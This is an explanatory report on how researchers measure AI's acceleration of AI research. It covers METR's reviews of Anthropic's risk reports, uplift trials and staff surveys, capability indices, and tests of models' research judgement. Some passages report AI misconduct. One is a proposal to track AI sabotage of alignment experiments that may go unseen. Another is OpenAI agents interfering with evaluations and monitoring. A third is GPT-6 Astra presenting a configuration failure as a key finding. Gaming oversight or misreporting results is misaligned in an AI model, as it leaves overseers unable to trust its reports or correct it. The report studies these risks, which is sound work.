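The public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was confident the factor was below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

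The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR saw far more than Anthropic has published. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material included data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could undermine efforts to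 make AI development safer. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR writes that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them similar access to its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures such as the automation index. Regular access would let outsiders check how these figures change over time and whether Anthropic has changed how it calculates them.

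### Measures that outside researchers have proposed

Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outside groups, with support from governments, track measures besides benchmarks. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the share that goes to things like computing power instead of people. This share should rise if agents replace human work. It would also rise if a company bought more chips for a larger training run, so tracking the computing power that agents use separately would help.

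Another measure is how researchers spend their time. If they move from writing code to choosing experiments and checking results, AI has probably taken over much of the coding. Time records could also show that oversight is weakening, which code counts and running times would not. If agents produce ten times as many results but people spend the same number of hours checking them, each result gets a tenth of the attention.

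OpenAI's November publication takes up similar ideas, comparing spending on agents with the cost of human labour and looking at where researchers spend their time. It also includes an index of how capable OpenAI's models are, which is closer to an output of research than lines of code or hours of running time are.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to record incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. One example they give in a post about the paper is an AI that sabotages alignment experiments, which test whether AI systems will behave as people intend. A company can count only the incidents it detects, so a falling count could mean that its models behave better or that they hide misbehaviour better. Anthropic's figures on blocked actions come fairly close to this measure but have the same ambiguity.

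The two companies have also begun to share a more direct measure of results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, and lower is better. It is a result of the research and doesn't depend on how much code agents wrote.

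Loss also falls when a company trains with more computing power, though, so a drop in loss doesn't show who or what caused it. Loss also doesn't measure progress in reinforcement learning, so a company could make rapid progress in that area without any change in its loss. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit.

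Measures that trigger restrictions need to be harder to manipulate than measures that only inform the public. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes thresholds for automated AI R&D. Companies that passed one would have incentives to move resources to other work, such as building applications. If the threshold used Anthropic's index, a company close to it would have a reason to rate its tasks at level 3 instead of level 4. Because pairs of staff agree on a rating only 35% of the time, an inspector would struggle to show that such a rating was wrong.

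## How much faster AI research has become

Researchers have tried three ways to measure how much faster AI research has become, which counts of code and agent hours can't show. They have timed people on tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, asked researchers how much more they get done with AI, and tracked how quickly new models improve. The first two methods measure uplift, which is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. The third reflects everything a company does, including work done without AI. Published figures range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they come from different dates and measure different things.

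### Trials with and without AI

In the best-known trial, AI made experienced developers slower. METR had 16 open-source developers work on 246 real tasks, Fortune reported, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers therefore couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it, which would have exaggerated its benefit.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

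METR collected the data between February and June 2025, when coding agents were new, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because most later figures on uplift are also self-estimates.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR also offered lower pay, which probably changed who signed up.

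Developers who benefit most from AI have the most reason to avoid trials that require working without it, and their absence lowers the measured speedup. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of all developers and does nothing for the rest. If everyone who benefits stays away, even a perfectly run trial will show no effect. It has also become harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer can leave an agent running and work on something else.

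Some posts nevertheless said the new research had found an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* points out that METR did not conclude this. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

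The refusals are some evidence that AI helps. But a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster, and the developers in the first trial were also convinced that AI was helping them.

METR's November 2026 trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 avoids the problem by giving everyone AI, but this means it can only compare one model with another. It may soon be impossible to measure how much AI helps with ordinary research work compared with using none, because few people will remember how to do the work without AI or agree to try.

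### Researchers' own estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so in theory the answers leave out extra work that AI made possible.

Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and, it notes, METR found that developers overestimate their uplift. The poll was informal and voluntary, and was run on Slack, so it probably attracted enthusiasts. But the question gave 1.25× as an example, which may have pulled some answers down.

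Developers in the 2025 trial believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, the fourfold gain would really be about 2.7. The error need not be the same for different people using much better tools, but even a sizeable correction would leave a large gain.

METR's own survey produced lower numbers. Technical workers reported in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis). Value is a stricter measure than output, because a researcher who runs four times as many experiments has not quadrupled the value of their work if most of those experiments are less promising than the ones they would have run before.

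#### METR's review of an earlier survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR concluded in a review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers (ones that match reality on average) to such questions.

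METR also objected that the argument built on the survey overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR notes that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including the survey itself. Anthropic was more open with METR about its next report, in August.

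The March poll's sample was easily large enough that METR would have had no reason to object to its size, but respondents still had to choose from fixed answers. By November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12× from the company's internal models. The rise from 4× to 12× probably reflects real improvement, since people had no obvious reason to exaggerate three times as much after eight months. The 12× figure itself is more doubtful, because few people can reliably imagine how long a year's work would have taken without tools they now use every day.

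### How fast the models improve

A company's researchers could be wrong about their own speed, but if they really are working much faster, its models should eventually improve faster too. Checking this requires a measure that doesn't saturate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its standard form,

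expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, no model has to take every test, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one even if they have no benchmark in common.

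Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR calls AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

#### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's chart, the best score rose from about 153 to about 161. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken six months.

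The estimated acceleration depends heavily on which model is assumed to have started the faster trend. If it began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the next major model, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate rests almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model could explain it.

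There were reasons to think Mythos was such a model. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, and a company can move up to a given size only once. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. It also interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, who had worked with earlier, weaker models, and attributed those gains to human research. The Mythos jump was therefore poor evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, even if progress had become faster.

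That same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch fitted several kinds of trend to past data and checked which best predicted results it had held back.

#### METR's assessment

By November, METR had seen enough unreleased models to test whether Mythos was a one-off. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

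Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a growth rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, part of the past year's gain won't repeat, but progress is still considerably faster than before.

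The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

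Brinsa notes that "most" of the METR staff involved shared the headline judgement, and METR limits it to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported, without these qualifications, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

#### A late arrival?

In a comment thread titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested after METR's assessment that Anthropic's models may instead have begun improving faster because the company was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. The blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

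This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since OpenAI was already improving quickly during METR's baseline period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and it saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't tell how well they address this objection.

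An industry can also appear to speed up when none of its companies has. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and Anthropic's by a factor of about 10. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate climbs towards 10, even if neither company's growth rate changes. The same can happen on a capability chart when a faster-improving company takes the lead, which is a good reason to look at each company separately.

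#### Pre-training loss and algorithmic progress

OpenAI's pre-training loss suggests that it, like Anthropic, is moving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

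The sevenfold estimate of how much OpenAI's research has sped up is almost certainly too high, because some of the company's earlier progress doesn't appear in pre-training loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pre-training barely improved in those years, so any return to it would look like a dramatic acceleration.

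METR is confident that more computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's faster progress. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress (better methods, which get a more capable model from the same computing power) has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. If Kaplan is right, Anthropic's progress depends mostly on how fast it finds better methods, which is the part that AI researchers could speed up.

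Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Neither claim shows how much of the algorithmic progress came from people and how much from AI.

### From overall progress to researchers' speed

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to isolate AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. They took METR's estimate of the overall acceleration and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed gives about the same answer:

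1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

The estimate therefore isn't independent support for METR's. If METR's guess of 80% is wrong, the 1.7 is wrong too. The 1.7 estimate surprised the group, whose most aggressive model in August had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's preferred method at that time, which was to estimate how quickly the uplift of software engineers at AI companies was growing and extend the trend.

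An overall speedup of 1.7 requires an uplift much larger than 1.7. Cotra uses effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithms, to explain why. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more computing power it would have taken to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

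AI researchers improve algorithms but don't make the company's chips arrive faster. Suppose effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows by 10 units a year, with 6 from algorithms and 4 from additional training compute. If training compute still adds 4, doubling the yearly growth to 20 requires 16 from algorithms, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be roughly 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

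Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research work × experiment compute).

If experiment compute doesn't change, research work has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the work. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Ten times the work here means everyone does everything ten times as fast, which would help more than having ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate with one another.

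Cotra finds that this agrees "surprisingly well" with the 12× that Anthropic's staff report. The match is encouraging but easy to overrate, because it depends on assumptions that could plausibly be different. If algorithms supply 8 of the 10 units, which is closer to Kaplan's description, algorithmic progress needs to speed up only 2.25-fold. The research work would then need to speed up about 5-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

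Estimates of how much uplift speeds up progress vary widely. In the spring, Anthropic judged that its staff's fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift of roughly 40×, compared with about 10× on Cotra's estimate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that a fourfold uplift would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies that doubling the pace would take less than 10×. Nobody has measured this relationship, so even a perfect survey of researchers wouldn't show how fast AI is improving.

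Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", so the company has to judge how much AI has sped up progress. Cotra describes the threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

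### Why the measurements disagree

| Measurement | Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | February to June 2025 | The same kind of work without AI | 0.84× work per hour |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Early 2026 | Own estimate of work without AI | 1.6–2.1× value |
| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | Own estimate of work without AI | 4× output |
| Informal reports by Anthropic's staff, from Cotra | November 2026 | Own estimate of work without AI | 12× uplift |
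| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2025 to October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9× growth in capability |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Historical pace | 1.7× progress due to AI |

Some of the disagreement arises because the models of late 2026 are far better than those of early 2025. The tasks also differ. METR's developers were experts in open-source software, while Anthropic's researchers run experiments and debug training jobs, often on code that Claude wrote and with agents designed partly for their use. The same AI model could easily slow down METR's developers and speed up Anthropic's researchers.

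A larger difference comes from work that people would not have done without AI. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and half reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the same work takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, an uplift of 40 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.8. If the researcher then spends the 18 hours saved writing more code, the week's work would have taken 220 hours without AI: 200 of coding and 20 of everything else. Measured by this larger output, the uplift is 220 ÷ 40 = 5.5.

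Both figures are correct. A randomised trial with a fixed list of tasks would produce a figure close to 1.8, while a researcher thinking about everything they produced last week might well answer 5.5. Anthropic tried to get the lower kind of figure by asking in its poll about projects that people would have done anyway, but it acknowledges that its staff have often moved into different kinds of work as models improved. The additional code is presumably worth somewhere between nothing and the full number of hours people would have needed to write it, and the only way to find out where in that range it falls would be to measure its effect on later models.

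That effect takes time to appear. A researcher who finds a better training method with AI's help still has to try it on small models, persuade colleagues to use it in a large training run, and wait for the run and the tests to finish. The March poll was about Mythos Preview, which nobody outside Anthropic had seen yet. Improvements staff made with it could hardly have reached Opus 4.7 a few weeks later, so that model's return to the old trend isn't evidence that the reported fourfold uplift was false.

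dprkay also expects a reasonably long delay before a new model affects research. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which is roughly what a delay of several months would produce, though a steady improvement in the tools would look much the same. If the delay is about half a year, the research that Anthropic's staff did in the autumn, when they were reporting a 12× uplift, will first show up in models released in spring 2027.

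## Whether AI can choose research directions and check results

A researcher who gets twelve times as much done with AI may still be the one who decides what to work on and whether the results are any good. An AI system that oversaw its own development would have to make both decisions well. This takes research judgement, which researchers often call taste. It means knowing which problems are worth attacking, which experiment to run next and which results to trust. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best models are already good at picking experiments once someone has set the problem and supplied a way to score the results. They are worse at noticing that a result is wrong, and there is little good evidence on whether they can pick problems.

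### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested its models on real decisions by its own researchers. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course for a while. Claude models read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

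Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, a difference of about 17 of the 129 moments. Because both models were tested on the same moments, this gap is reasonable evidence that the newer one makes better suggestions.

The 64% is a poor guide to how Mythos Preview compares with a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments where it already knew the researcher had gone wrong. Even a less skilled researcher would often find a better move at such moments. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and it ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. In that test, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

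An overall figure would depend on how often researchers take detours, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose a share d of their decisions are detours, all the rest are strong, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Then

share won = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d).

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It wins half the time only if 68% of decisions are detours. Real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, but Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to go wrong that often. So letting the model make every decision in April would probably have made the research worse. It could still have been useful as a second opinion, especially if it could tell when a researcher was about to go wrong, but the test doesn't measure that ability.

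Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either, so the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to imagine the result of the model's. This probably favours the model at a detour, where its suggestion is compared with a known failure, and it favours the researcher at a strong moment. The true figures may therefore be closer together than 64% and 20%.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of attempts that share the same work up to one decision, after which agents followed each option to the end. A model sees the task, the shared work and the two options, and has to pick the option that led to the better result according to the task's own grader. The method requires tasks with a grader, but Anthropic's researchers were often working on problems without one.

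### Designing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also shows models the results of their choices, and it separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model being tested only describes the experiments to run. A second agent, always running on Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

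Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent but without AI advice on what to try. At least two experts worked on each task, and the better attempt became the standard for comparison. A model's score is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs

to reach the same result. Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. It would thus need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. With only eight tasks the figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is slightly better than the best human attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123.

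The best models are reaching good answers much sooner, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final results after the full 40 hours have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' results, with no sign of acceleration. The slower trend matters more to a company that wants a better training method and can wait for it.

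None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything, or good research may seldom require invention.

### Choosing the problem

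Every *TasteVal* task comes with its problem already chosen. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models instead read seven recent papers about language processing, and each proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper, once working alone and once as a team. The agents predicted the outcomes and ranked their proposals. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments.

AI auditors and novelty judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would have listed. Many of the rest were obvious next steps, and 44% of all the proposals appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams. Anthropic's agents in the weak-to-strong study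 also converged until people gave them different starting points. If several companies let similar models set their research agendas, they might all pursue the same directions.

The agents were worse at choosing among their ideas than at producing them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The auditors were themselves language models, so they may have been wrong where they disagreed with the agents. Poor ranking hardly matters when an experiment takes 45 minutes on one chip, because a company can run all five, but choosing the right experiment is most of the skill when each one needs thousands of chips for weeks.

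AI companies don't appear to let agents choose research directions yet. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. Stronger evidence comes from METR's risk assessment of agents inside four leading companies, which Kanke cites. METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The agents may not be good enough, or the companies may not want to give up those decisions.

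Epoch AI's *InnovationEval* tests whether agents can discover a training method as good as one that people discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, where a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch chose models that had not been exposed to the paper describing the method. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

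That result is disappointing for the agents, but the comparison is demanding. This method is a single discovery that people published because it worked, and nobody knows how many other researchers looked for something similar and failed. A fairer, though expensive, test would be to give a group of human researchers the same starting point and budget.

Choosing questions also seems to be the harder part outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred those of almost all the models released in 2026 more than half the time. When judging how much the question would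 teach anyone, they still mostly preferred Snyder's work to the newest models' proposals.

However, the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in their field, or whether people value some questions partly because a person came up with them. AI research has a firmer test, which is whether a research direction eventually leads to a better model. But the answer may take months, and several other things have usually changed by then.

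### Judging what comes back

A researcher also has to decide whether a result is real. Training the same model twice with different random numbers gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain from a single run. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, and it tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually changed one thing at a time.

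Epoch AI saw more serious mistakes when it gave models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to planning and running research, and Epoch graded the work by the standards it sets for people. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

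An engineer would probably have found the cause within minutes, because a model that stops mid-sentence has an obvious problem. But someone who read only the write-up would have believed something false about the models. An AI system directing the research might have based the next month of experiments on that belief.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led the October test, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. It had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

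The newer models that Epoch graded in November still fell short of its standard for employees on every task. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models met Epoch's standard for contractors at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

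That last result is a problem for any company that uses a model to check work by the same model or a closely related one, as Anthropic does with its automated code reviewer. The reviewer would have caught a third of past bugs, which is a real gain because skilled engineers had missed them, but it would have missed the other two-thirds, as the engineers did. Running it again might not help much, since it would tend to miss the same bugs. Anthropic's engineers also wrote much of the older code themselves, and the reviewer could do worse on code that contains mistakes Claude tends to make.

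AI reviewers of research papers have similar limits. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Google that beat the best published result on 86 of 107 problems drawn from recent papers. Two automated reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average for papers accepted at leading conferences. One was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes "cannot be trusted in isolation". That study also had reviewers examine the files behind each paper, and they found three kinds of failure.

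Besides asking for ratings, Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm every reported number, checked that the 1,814 references existed, and compared the written methods with the code. AI can probably do this kind of checking more thoroughly than human reviewers, who rarely have time to run any code. But it wouldn't catch an error like the one in GPT-6 Astra's pilot, where the numbers were accurate but the interpretation was wrong.

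Checking becomes harder still if the agents interfere with it, as agents at OpenAI did with evaluations and monitoring in 2026. The company shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks while it tightened security. People made that decision even though it set back their own research considerably. An AI system in charge of its own development would have to be willing to do the same when it suspected a copy of itself. People also can't act on interference until they find out about it, and at Anthropic they already depend on software to select the few transcripts they read.

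### Is judgement just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a while and then acquire. Its example is explaining why a joke is funny, which also once seemed to need something models didn't have. The rapid improvement on *TasteVal* fits this view. Jaffe and Sherburn add that companies may not yet be training models for this skill directly, in which case progress could speed up once they do.

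The opposing argument is that judgement about research directions is a different kind of skill from those AI has learned so far. Reinforcement learning works best with many attempts and a clear score for each. Karpathy's autoresearch gives an agent about 100 scored attempts in a night, but a research programme that takes six months to show results allows only two attempts a year, and people may still disagree about whether each one succeeded. Anthropic accepts that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data.

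For four of the tasks in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so a model had to work out for itself how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts they were measured against could see their scores.

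If the drops are real, they give some support to both sides. The models were about half as efficient without the score, so they do depend on it. But Opus 5.0 without a score was still several times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with one, which suggests that the ability to work without a score is improving as well. Opus 5.0 often predicted what the hidden test contained and built its own test from similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

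Models are improving more slowly at predicting how an experiment will turn out, a skill close to what people call research intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The accuracy of the best forecasts was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would not cover 90% of that distance until October 2030. But the same models already choose experiments better than experts do on these tasks, so highly accurate prediction may not be necessary when experiments are cheap.

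Another reply is that AI development needs little inspired judgement. Clark mostly sees AI research as more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. People enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and ideas as important as the transformer (the network design behind current language models) arrive years apart. This is a good argument that AI could keep making progress without brilliant ideas, but a weaker one that AI could oversee the work, because somebody still has to decide what to enlarge and notice when something has broken. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported a failure in its pilot experiment as a discovery.

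#### What mathematics shows

When Clark wrote in the spring of 2026, the evidence for AI creativity in mathematics was modest. A team had tried a Gemini-based system on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the team thought one was interesting. Clark suspected that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November Hall and Myers described it as working through extremely complex ones "at a remarkable clip".

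These results count against the strongest version of the claim that AI needs constant scoring. A half-finished proof receives no score, and a system searching for a long proof has to judge which approaches are promising long before it knows whether any will work. That is a form of research judgement that many people in early 2026 thought AI was years away from having.

These mathematical results carry over only partly to AI research. A computer can check a finished proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. No such check exists for a claim that a new training method will still work at a hundred times the scale. Testing an idea in mathematics also takes only the computing power needed to think it through, whereas testing a training method may occupy a company's chips for weeks. And mathematicians had already chosen the problems, since an open problem becomes famous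 when generations of them agree that it matters. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems that people have selected, but only weak evidence that it can select such problems itself.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

If AI systems do both the building and the checking, an error in one model can end up in its successor. Clark illustrates the danger with an alignment technique (a way of making a model behave as its developers intend) that is 99.9% accurate. If each generation keeps 99.9% of what the previous one got right, then

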